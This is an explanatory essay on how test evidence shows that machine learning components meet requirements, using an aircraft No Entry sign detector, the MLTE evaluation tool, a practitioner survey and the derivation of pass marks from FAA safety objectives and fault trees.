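# Evidence that deployed machine learning systems meet their requirements, and how it supports go or no-go decisions

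## What does it mean to show by evidence that a machine learning system meets a requirement?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. To build a program that recognises a road sign, engineers collect thousands of photographs, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The result is a trained model. Someone must then decide whether a product containing the model is fit to use. They usually base this decision on evidence, which consists of recorded results, mostly from tests, that the makers offer to support a stated claim about the model or the product.

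### A sign detector in the cockpit

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears an area of the airport marked with No Entry signs. Software splits video from a forward-facing camera into still images, and a trained neural network classifies each image as showing a sign or not. Other software confirms a sign if enough of twelve such results are positive. A controller then issues a warning in the cockpit. It can also trigger the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out of the analysis.

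*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines an ML component as the trained model, the data pipeline that feeds it and any post-processing of its output. In the cockpit, that means the network, the software that prepares the images and the confirming step. The ML-enabled system is the whole product that relies on the component, and here it has to include the camera, the controller, the warning display and the pilots.

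The effect of an error depends on which part of the system makes it. If the network misses the sign in one image, the component may still confirm it from the other eleven. If the component fails to confirm the sign, the crew gets no warning, but the pilots are still looking out of the window. Pai treats their lookout as the main safeguard and the warning as an extra layer. The aircraft ends up where it should not be only if the pilots miss the sign too. Testing the network alone measures how often it misses the sign in an image, but not how often the component fails to confirm the sign or the pilots miss it. What counts as the component is also a choice. An earlier analysis of the same system, which Pai revises, put the confirming step in the controller and treated the network alone as the component, so "the component's failure rate" there meant the network's failure rate.

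A property is a characteristic that a model or system must have, such as accuracy, speed or tolerance of fog. Engineers also call it a quality attribute. A requirement states the property in a form that a product can meet or fail, such as "the network shall detect the sign in at least nine images out of ten." Many requirements on a component follow from what the whole system must do, and Lewis and colleagues call these system-derived. For example, a detector must be fast as well as accurate so that its warning comes before the aircraft has passed the sign.

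Developers cannot test every property on the component alone. Lewis and colleagues gathered quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, sorted them into 80 groups, and judged 44 of the groups testable on a component and 10 testable only on the full system. For example, a component's developers cannot by themselves check co-existence, the ability to share a computer with other programs without harming them, although it may well limit how much memory the component can use. In practice, attention goes to accuracy. When the same researchers asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test, accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and the next most frequent answers about 6% each. Lewis and colleagues call this "overwhelming dominance". That is a strong phrase for a small survey whose question combined what practitioners test with what they should test,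 but it is believable that accuracy gets the most attention.

Requirements also depend on how a system is used, so the same network could face different requirements in different roles. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector in more than one role. Aviation grades software by design assurance level, a scale for how rigorous the development must be, with A the strictest. If the pilot keeps watch and has full control, a failure has minor effects and the detector can be assigned level D. The paper aims to bring the detector up to level C. If the detector's output feeds the decisions of a system that controls the aircraft autonomously, the level can rise to B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

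### Verification and validation

*System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. NASA's guidance for systems engineers defines validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Engineers would verify the sign detector by checking whether the network finds nine signs in ten. To validate it, they would check whether crews who get its warning at a working airport stop in time, and therefore whether nine in ten was the right requirement.

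The vocabulary can mislead newcomers. Machine learning practitioners use "validation data" for examples they set aside to tune a model during development. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) uses "validator" for a rule that compares a measured value with an acceptable range. Passing such a check is a form of verification, and it doesn't show whether the range was the right one.

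*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) takes an old example from Leveson, about ordinary software, which shows that the two questions can have very different answers. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and the requirement for emergencies read, "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean the values that the software sets, such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve to add catalyst. The software left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. A tester who read the requirement as the programmers did would have passed the program.

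Shaw uses the case to distinguish four things that people tend to confuse: the need in the world, the requirement written down to represent it, the specification of the machine, and the code. Verification mostly covers the specification and the code. Getting from the requirement to the specification takes knowledge of both the reactor and the program, a combination few people have.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

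Confidence in conventional aviation software comes from a disciplined development process. Engineers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code that traces back to the design, and test until the tests have exercised the code thoroughly. They do not assign the software a failure probability, because a bug is a mistake to be found and corrected, whereas hardware wears out at random and so has a failure rate. Pai notes that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid numerical reliability for software and call for more rigorous development where the effects of failure are worse.

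A learned model breaks the trace from requirements to implementation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its intended behaviour emerges from training data and not from "shall" statements, and that nobody can tell from a weight which requirement it implements. The first point is slightly too broad, since Pai writes ten good "shall" statements for the sign detector and its component. The more detailed requirements below those are missing. An engineer who could write them would have little need for machine learning, but no engineer can specify which patterns of pixels make up a No Entry sign.

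Security certification has the same gap. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, a claim can be a list that a tester checks item by item, such as the supported encryption methods and key sizes. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, observes that a classifier has no such list, and that there is still no settled answer on what to claim about a classifier or how to check the claim.

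Without a specification, the data must serve much of the same purpose, and engineers are less used to checking data than code. Shaw gives the example of the security firm CrowdStrike, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 by sending out a flawed configuration file. The firm had validated its last code release months before, but the configuration file was data. The outages were not caused by a learned model, but learned models get nearly all their behaviour from data.

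The standard measures of thorough testing also fail for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have exercised, because an unexercised branch may hide a bug. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues remark, a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that the network has been tested thoroughly.

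Testers also need to know the right answer. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), traditional testing assumes deterministic behaviour and a well-defined test oracle (a source of correct answers to compare with), and machine learning violates both assumptions. The oracle problem is mild for No Entry signs, since a person can label the pictures, but a patient's notes may have no single correct summary. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) describe a partial solution called metamorphic testing, in which testers check a relation between outputs. If making an image slightly brighter changes the answer, testers can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct answer. The paper adds that there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

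Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that machine learning systems can give different outcomes for the same inputs over repeated runs. This is true of training, which often involves chance, and of language models that pick each word by a weighted draw, but not of the sign detector. Once its weights are fixed, it gives the same answer for the same image every time, even when that answer is wrong. Ordinary software with a bug behaves the same way, except that in the network nobody can find the faulty line and repair it.

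Why, then, speak of a failure probability at all? Pai's answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. Let p(x) be how often an input x turns up in service, and let wrong(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

Pr(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Suppose that a network misses every sign in low sun and gets everything else right. At an airport where one sign image in a hundred has low sun in it, the failure probability is 1%. At an airport where one in five does, it is 20%, and no weight has changed. A failure rate therefore belongs to a model in stated operating conditions, the places, inputs and circumstances for which the system has approval (in aviation and driving, the operational design domain). Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so engineers estimate the rate from a sample of test images and have to hope, or better show, that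 the sample resembles service. The average can also hide a good deal. A pilot who taxis past the same badly lit sign every evening may get no warning on any of them.

Pai acknowledges that treating a systematic error as if it were a random hardware fault departs from conventional practice. Shaw is more sceptical. She calls the statistical basis of machine learning unsound, meaning that it does not permit rigorous reasoning, and argues that the foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. This seems too strong for a fixed sign detector, because engineers can bound its error rate by testing it on a representative sample. But she is right that such a bound falls short of a proof about code, which can cover every input, because a sampled error rate gives no guarantee about the next input.

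Regulators have begun to build a substitute. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required and copes with inputs it has not seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration is proceeding case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. It is also concerned that a joint industry standard, still in draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, focuses on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model. These approaches are still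 unsettled. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on them.

### From a goal to a decision

The steps below lead from the wish for a safe system to the decision to use it, with the sign detector as the example.

| Link | In the sign detector's case |
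|---|---|
| System goal | The crew gets a warning before the aircraft enters a prohibited area. |
| Requirement on the model | The network detects the sign in at least nine images out of ten. |
| Measurement | Engineers run the network on labelled test images and compute the share of signs it finds. |
| Result | They record the value, say 93%, with the model version and the test set. |
| Verdict | A validator compares 93% with the pass mark of 90% and returns "met". |
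| Argument | An assurance case, a structured argument that rests on evidence, joins this verdict to others about the camera, the controller and the crew. |
| Decision | The responsible people deploy the system, withhold it, or deploy it within limits, such as daylight only. |
| Monitoring | The operator watches the system in service for changes in its performance or surroundings. |

Research along this chain is uneven. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found much work on testing the model on its own but little on testing the integrated system or following it after deployment. The middle of the chain is also where tools help most. Maffey and colleagues, for example, built one for collecting results that "attest to the satisfaction of particular properties".

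The main difficulty is that every step in the argument can be correct and the conclusion still false. People check each step against the one before it, such as the verdict against the pass mark and the measurement against the requirement. But the conclusion is about an aircraft on a taxiway, and it also depends on conditions that no step covers. Pai's derivation assumes that the camera is calibrated and stably mounted, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. These assumptions are reasonable for deriving a number, but if the camera's bracket worked loose, the crew could get no warning even though the network had met every resulting requirement, with honest tests and correct arithmetic.

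Evidence can also become insufficient gradually, as people rely more on a successful system. The sign detector's requirements are modest because pilots keep their own lookout. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that the confidence people require of them should rise accordingly. If the detector works well for two years and crews come to depend on it, it will have become a main safeguard. Its test results would still be as good as on the day of approval, but they were only judged sufficient for a backup.

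## How does a test result become evidence that a property holds?

Suppose engineers time the sign detector's network and find that it classifies an image in 180 milliseconds. This result is evidence that the network is fast enough only if someone knows how fast it needed to be, which version the engineers timed, and what images and hardware they used.

In many projects, no single person knows all of this. Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, described this problem in US defence work. The data scientists who build a model often have no requirements to test against, no knowledge of the wider system and no representative test data. The software engineers who receive the model do not know how to test it and get no documentation to help them.

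Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a process, supported by free software, for settling these facts early and keeping them together. In *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, Dotterrer recalls that classmates at Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center started it to bring some of the rigour of software engineering to machine learning. A team at the university's Software Engineering Institute now develops it.

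### Earlier ways of recording results

Maffey and colleagues, who described the first version of MLTE in 2023, argue that earlier ways of recording how good a model is do not connect results with requirements. These include model cards, which are short documents that describe a trained model and its performance, and a 2017 rubric by Breck and colleagues for scoring how ready a machine learning system is for production, which covers much more than accuracy. They also include tools that log every training run or come with ready-made checks. A model card for the sign detector could correctly report 93% of signs found and 180 milliseconds per image, and a reader still could not tell whether either figure was good enough for a taxiing aircraft.

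The objection to model cards is fair but a little harsh. A published model may end up in products its developers have never heard of, and they cannot list those products' requirements in advance. A model card is much more useful for choosing a model than for approving a product that uses it.

Much of the software for evaluating models also reports scores without checking whether they are acceptable. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of such programs, found that 45.6% could build dashboards and 40.4% could publish results to leaderboards. Only 8.8% automatically compared new results with old ones and raised an alert when a metric fell below a set threshold.

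### From negotiation to report

The 2023 version of MLTE has five steps:

1. The developers meet the system's owners and other interested people, and they agree on an accuracy goal and a way to measure it. For the sign detector, this could be the share of signs that the network finds.
2. The developers train and test the model, as many times as necessary, until it beats an agreed baseline. This is internal model testing.
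3. Everyone meets again to negotiate requirements beyond accuracy, such as speed, robustness and running costs.
4. The developers test the model against those requirements. This is system-dependent model testing, because the requirements come from the system that the model will join.
5. The software combines the results into a report that people outside the development team can read.

The second meeting exists because goals tend to shift early in a machine learning project, when nobody knows how much the data will support. But if a team waits until then to discuss speed, it could spend months on an accurate network and then learn that it is too slow for the aircraft's computer. In MLTE's current documentation, negotiation is continuous and teams share facts such as the deployment environment at the start, which should catch some of these cases.

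### One requirement, from property to verdict

Steps 3 and 4 use four terms, illustrated here with invented figures for a requirement that the network answer within 200 milliseconds.

| Term | Meaning in the 2023 version | The 200-millisecond requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A characteristic that the model must have to be acceptable | Speed of response |
| Measurement | A function that assesses something related to the property | Time 1,000 images on the aircraft's own computer and take the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of the answers arrive |
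| Result | The value that the measurement produces, which the software stores | 180 milliseconds |
| Validator | A function that compares the value with an acceptable range | 180 is no more than 200, so the requirement is met |

Maffey and colleagues point out that a property is abstract, meaning that there may be many ways to assess it, and the choice can determine whether a system passes. "Answer within 200 milliseconds" could refer to the median time, the 95th percentile or the maximum. Suppose that in the same run the median was 120 milliseconds and the slowest image took 410. The network passes if the engineers use the median or the 95th percentile, but fails if they use the maximum.

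The textbook chapter *Quality Attributes of ML Components* notes that the time a model takes can depend on the input, so people commonly report the median or the 90th percentile, but neither shows how slow the slowest answers are. Whether those answers matter depends on the rest of the system. The sign detector's confirming step combines twelve results, so one slow result may do little harm, but several in a row could delay the warning until the aircraft has passed the sign. A percentile doesn't show whether slow results are scattered or consecutive.

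The engineers also have to decide when to start timing. The crew experiences the total delay, but timing only the network leaves out the software that prepares the images. The chapter gives a similar case, in which a model runs on a remote server and the connection adds to the model's delay.

### The current tool

The software has changed a good deal since the prototype, and PyPI's *MLTE* page lists version 2.7.0. The most useful change is in how teams write requirements. In the prototype, a specification was a list of properties. The published example lists two, the model's efficacy at its task and the computation needed to train it, and gives no values for either. Developers set the acceptable range separately by writing validators.

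Teams now write each requirement as a quality attribute scenario, a six-part template from software architecture. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applies these scenarios to testing models. Filling in the six parts removes most of the ambiguity from the 200-millisecond requirement.

| Part of the scenario | Entry for the sign detector |
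|---|---|
| Quality | Speed of response |
| Stimulus | A still image arrives |
| Source of the stimulus | The software that splits the camera's video |
| Environment | Normal taxiing, with the computer's other programs running |
| Response | The network classifies the image |
| Response measure | At most 200 milliseconds for at least 95% of images |

A team can fill in all six parts and still not have a testable requirement. In an example from MLTE's documentation, an app that identifies flowers in a public garden must identify them in blurry pictures at the same rate as in sharp ones. Before anyone can write a validator for this requirement, it needs a defined level of blur and a tolerance for the difference between the two rates, since measured rates will almost never be exactly equal. Two other requirements for the same app are better. The model must be right at least 90% of the time wherever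 in the garden the visitor takes the picture, and it must run without memory errors on the garden's loan devices, which have 512 megabytes of memory.

The scenarios go into a negotiation card, a long form the team fills in together and keeps revising. The card also has fields for the system's goals, the baseline, the data's source, labelling and usage rights, and the computer that will run the model. Separate fields cover the risk of a false positive and the risk of a false negative. For the sign detector, a false positive might stop an aircraft for no reason, while a false negative leaves the crew without a warning. Writing down both risks makes it harder for the team to treat "accuracy" as a single number.

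Each scenario leads to one or more test cases. In MLTE's *test_case* code, a test case has a name, a goal, the identifiers of its scenarios, a measurement, a validator and a note. The identifiers let a reader trace a verdict back to the requirement behind it, a connection that model cards and checklists lack. The measurement and validator are optional at first, so a team can agree on what to test before it knows how. A test case without a validator cannot pass by accident, because the program stops with an error if someone tries to validate it.

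Setting the pass mark before collecting evidence is also an improvement, because the team cannot choose a mark to suit the result, at least on the first attempt. In the MLTE user guide's example, the test case already contains an accuracy pass mark of 0.98 when the developers start collecting evidence.

Teams that do not know how to test a property can search a test catalogue, a collection of test code sorted by quality attribute. An organisation can add its own tests so that, for example, other teams can reuse one team's method for measuring robustness to blur. Reusing the code saves work, but a pass mark copied with it was set for a different system.

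When the tests run, the software stores each measured value with a record of the measurement that produced it. The user guide now calls the stored value, such as 180 milliseconds, "evidence" and the verdict, such as "met", a "test result", whereas the 2023 paper used "result" for both. The software stores everything in temporary memory by default, so a team has to choose a permanent store if it wants to keep its records. It files the records under the model's name and version, but the developer can type any text for these. The stored evidence helps an honest team stay organised, but it does not prove to an outsider that the named model produced the numbers. That requires signed or otherwise provable records.

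The report then shows the verdicts beside the relevant parts of the negotiation card. If the stakeholders are satisfied, the documentation calls the model "production-ready", meaning that it meets the requirements the team defined. Otherwise they negotiate again over whether the requirements were realistic or whether the results mean new ones are needed. The Software Engineering Institute's *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation* (2024) says the reports help in deciding whether a model is ready for production. That is a narrower decision than whether to put the whole system into service.

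In defence projects, the evidence may also have to pass between organisations. Lewis describes three stages of testing: by the contractor, by government developers and finally in the field. Separate organisations carry out these stages, with little contact between them. If a field test fails because of a fault in the model, the project may have to go back almost to the beginning. The institute plans to extend MLTE so that government testers receive the contractor's tests as well as the results. They could then rerun the tests and add to them, which would give them much better evidence than the reported results alone.

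### What users have reported

There is little independent information on whether MLTE works. Maffey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet evaluated it with practitioners. A year later, Lewis told a defence conference that the Army's AI Integration Center was using it in model development, with "very positive feedback and results". However, the center helped to create the tool. Lewis's slides also include no figures or description of what changed. As of 2026, Lewis and colleagues list a user study of their quality model within MLTE as future work.

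A meeting about speed before training begins will plausibly prevent some slow models. Most of the benefit may come from the meeting, in which case a team could get it with a shared document and no special software. Comparing similar teams with and without the tool would help show how much of the benefit comes from the tool.

### Choosing which properties to test

A team can negotiate only about properties that someone thinks of. To help teams think of more properties, Lewis and colleagues published a quality model in 2026, a structured list of attributes that developers can test on an ML component. MLTE now uses it to organise both the negotiation and the test catalogue.

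The researchers started from 163 attributes, some of them from a study by the travel company Booking.com. Two software engineers and two data scientists from the team wrote each attribute on a card, sorted the cards into the 80 groups, and judged where each group belongs. Developers can test 44 of the groups on the component, and 10 concern only the whole system. Most of the rest are system attributes that also place requirements on the component, as co-existence does. Forty of the 44 testable groups, including fairness and speed, place system-derived requirements on the component too.

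These counts rest on judgement. Before discussion, the four researchers' agreement scored about 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call this moderate and say they expected no better from people with such different backgrounds. They then talked until they agreed. Another team could well have reached a number other than 44, but the exact figure matters less than specialists' disagreement about what a component test can cover.

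After more merging and removal, the final model has 30 attributes in seven categories.

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
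| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | Compliance, fairness, inclusivity, and consideration of economic, health and safety, and societal and ethical risks |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

Accuracy comes under functional correctness, and the 200-millisecond requirement comes under time behaviour. Some attributes are much easier to measure than others. Measuring time behaviour requires a clock. The model defines understandability as how easily people can understand the component's code and design choices, so measuring it would probably require a study of people.

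### The survey of 22 practitioners

To check the model, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 invited practitioners in August and September 2025. The practitioners came from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company. Apart from accuracy and a few others, they mentioned most properties only once or twice. Drift (a change over time in the data a model receives) and fairness came up twice each, and privacy once.

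Accuracy probably does lead, but the researchers' counting method exaggerates its lead. Its 19% share is about 24 answers from 22 people, so at least one person must have been counted more than once. The researchers grouped accuracy with related measures such as recall (the share of real cases that a model finds), so someone who listed three of these measures would have added three to the total.

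The respondents also rated the 30 attributes for importance and difficulty of testing. They considered reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness most important, and resistance to malicious use hardest to test, followed by resilience. Time behaviour was among the five easiest to test, yet latency made up only about 6% of the answers to the earlier question. Developers more likely neglect latency because nobody told them how fast the model had to be than because it is hard to test.

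Respondents disagreed most about the attributes under responsible AI, which include health and safety risks. More respondents rated these as unimportant to test than any other attributes. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the effort may seem too great for the return, or that people assume somebody else deals with these risks during data collection. The second explanation would be worrying if it were common. Respondents may also have seen safety as a matter for the whole system and not known what to test on a component, which would be reasonable.

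All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing finds more problems before production. This is weak support because the statement is easy to agree with and the answers are opinions about a benefit that nobody measured. More than half of the respondents were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them.

Each of the 22 respondents accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points in either direction, and these respondents were invited from three organisations. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and plan a larger evaluation. The survey shows that some practitioners think mainly about accuracy, but not how common this is across the field. The finer rankings, such as whether robustness matters more than portability,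 could easily change with a different 22 people.

### What a validator cannot judge

In MLTE's code, each *validator* stores a copy of its threshold so that an auditor can see it later. An information-only validator handles checks that nobody can automate, such as an expert's review of the training data. It records a comment and returns neither success nor failure, so a reader should not count it as a pass.

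The validator does not check whether the pass mark is appropriate. If the team had entered 2,000 milliseconds instead of 200, the validator would have returned "met" for a network that takes 1,500 milliseconds, and the warning might come too late to be useful. The team has to derive the number from an analysis of the system, such as calculating how far an aircraft travels while the software is working. MLTE provides a place to record the number and an occasion to discuss it, but no method for deriving it.

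A team can also change the pass mark after seeing the results. Under the documented process, a team whose model misses its baseline revisits the negotiation card, changes it if necessary, and then retrains the model. This is sensible if the original requirement was unrealistic. But a team under pressure could measure 230 milliseconds, raise the limit to 250, and report that every requirement is met. Anyone who relies on the report should find out whether a pass mark changed after the first results came in, and who agreed to the change.

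A validator has no information about where the test data came from. MLTE's documentation gives the example of a system that picks out a particular person's voice from recordings. The data set consists of phone calls to numbers in Pittsburgh's 412 area code. Suppose the model reaches its 90% pass mark on those calls and an agency then uses it on calls from Texas or Scotland. The stored verdict is still "met", although nobody knows how well the model works on those accents. The card records the source of the data, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch, but the software doesn't check for it.

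Several of the surveyed practitioners named this kind of mismatch as a main difficulty. One described their models' operating environment as "very, very fluid and disjoint". Another pointed out that testers usually don't know what a large language model was trained on, so they cannot rule out that it has already seen the test questions. Even a sound test may provide little evidence about a later version of the system. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) says these systems change so quickly that it is hard to generalise from particular tests to a decision about engineering or purchase.

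Finally, even a perfect set of verdicts covers only the properties on the list. Lewis and colleagues left data quality out of their model because they plan a separate model for it. They also removed scalability, the ability to handle growing demand, because they consider it mainly a property of the system. Yet scalability was among the ten properties respondents mentioned most often. Both decisions are defensible, but a team that treated the 30 attributes as complete would test neither data quality nor scalability, and its report would not show the omission.

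The same thing can happen within a single attribute. The quality model defines robustness as maintaining correct performance "under specified fault modes or conditions", so someone has to specify those modes and conditions. A team working through the list for the sign detector would be reminded to test robustness, and would probably think of fog and rain. If nobody thought of low sun, there would be no scenario, test case or validator for it, and the detector could meet all its requirements but miss every sign at sunset.

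## Where does the pass mark come from?

The sign detector's network is required to find the sign in nine images out of ten. Pai derives this requirement from a limit on how often the whole warning system may fail. Engineers judge how serious a missing warning would be, look up how often a failure that serious is allowed to happen, and divide this allowance among the parts of the system. They then calculate how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

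### From severity to a safety objective

Aviation regulators tolerate fairly frequent failures if the effects are slight, but require severe failures to be extremely rare. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the severity classes and frequency limits for large airplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
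|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective. The numbers go back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100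 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

The strictest number in the table therefore comes from an old accident rate and two round estimates. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason, but the safety record results from the whole design practice, not the numbers alone. Under the same guidance, it is also required that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

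Pai classes a missing or false warning about a No Entry sign as a minor failure, which allows one per 1,000 flight hours under the FAA's guidance for small airplanes. The pilots' own lookout justifies this lenient class. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the pilots' lookout affects the pass mark only through the choice of class. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes a version of the detector that can also make emergency stops. Its failures count as major, which makes the limit 100 times stricter.

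The FAA does not require a calculation for minor failures because it regards commonly accepted industry practice as sufficient. Aviation has no comparable established practice for machine learning, so the calculation is more useful for a machine learning system than for a conventional warning light.

### Dividing the allowance with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, engineers join them with an OR gate, and their probabilities roughly add if the failures are rare. If all of them must happen together, engineers use an AND gate, and the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

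The unwanted event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. The cockpit's warning system, the controller, other hardware or the ML component may cause it. The sign detector has a single chain of parts from camera to cockpit, with no backup, so the failure of any part makes the detector fail, and all the parts must share one allowance for failure. The tree does not include ordinary software bugs, which have no failure probability.

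The ML component's share of the failure allowance is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average and halves the figure, so the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai takes these figures from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, to make the two analyses comparable. Dividing the allowance differently would change the pass mark but not the method.

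Pai corrects one thing in the earlier tree, which treated a missing warning as equivalent to losing the warning function. Even when every part of the system works, the network can fail to recognise the sign, and the crew then gets no warning. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would leave this failure out of the tree.

### From one sign to one image

The detector has little time to find the sign. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds means one every 100 milliseconds, so a limit of 200 milliseconds per image would be too loose if the network handles one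 image at a time.

The component confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in 10% of images and that the misses are independent, like separate rolls of a ten-sided die. The binomial formula then gives the probability that the component misses the sign:

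Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(12 − k), summed over k = 7, 8, …, 12.

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the twelve images are misses. For exactly seven misses there are 792 ways, each with a probability of 0.1^7 · 0.9^5, for a total of about 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add about 0.3 in 100,000. The component therefore misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the 20 in 100,000 that the target allows, so a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough.

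The component would reach the limit at a miss rate of about 12.4%, so Pai's requirement of 10% leaves some margin. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if the component needed seven. Accepting five would make the network easier to build, but it would also cause more false warnings, because fewer mistaken detections could trigger one. Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

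Even a precise-looking pass mark can depend heavily on modelling choices. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different probability distribution for the same system and got a permitted miss rate of 19%, with five detections needed. In Pai's binomial model, that combination leads to about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target.

The formula's pass mark also changes suspiciously little when the requirement gets stricter. If the failure counted as major and the component's allowance fell by a factor of 100, the network would still be good enough with a miss rate of about 6%. Halving the miss rate reduces missed signs a hundredfold only because the formula treats twelve looks at one sign as twelve independent chances to see it.

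### When misses come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds are nearly identical. If low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides the sign in the next, and a network with fixed weights will probably make the same mistake again. If all twelve images always fail together, the confirming step gives no protection, and the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

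Much milder patterns of misses also prevent the system from meeting the target. The network misses 10% of images in every row of this table, and only the pattern changes.

| Pattern of misses | Signs missed per 10,000 | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign is equally hard and misses are independent | 0.5 | A quarter |
| Half the signs are easy and never missed; the network misses 20% of images of the others, independently | About 20 | Ten times |
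| The network misses all twelve images of one sign in ten | 1,000 | 500 times |

A network with a lower average miss rate per image can still miss more signs. A network that missed only 1% of images, but always missed all twelve images of the same sign together, would miss about 200 times as many signs as a network that missed 10% of images independently.

Research on driving gives reasons to expect some misses to last. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that successive detections are correlated because they depend mainly on features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may miss a distant black car, probably in part because black surfaces absorb the light, and the car will still be black in the next scan. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object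 Detectors* (2019) examines brief misses, in which a detector loses an object for one frame but finds it in the frames before and after. A rule such as six out of twelve copes well with brief misses but badly with lasting ones, and an average miss rate does not distinguish between them.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which a car follows another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented more collisions until the car was detecting the vehicle about 75% of the time, but further improvement made no difference. The length of the periods without any detection affected collisions much more than the detection rate did.

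In aviation, the FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also expects engineers to study whether failures are independent before relying on that assumption. By this definition, twelve misses caused by the same low sun count as one failure.

### How Pai defends the assumption

Pai says that the images are not independent, but argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" because they follow mathematically from it. Pai also argues that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated image sequences, without assuming independence.

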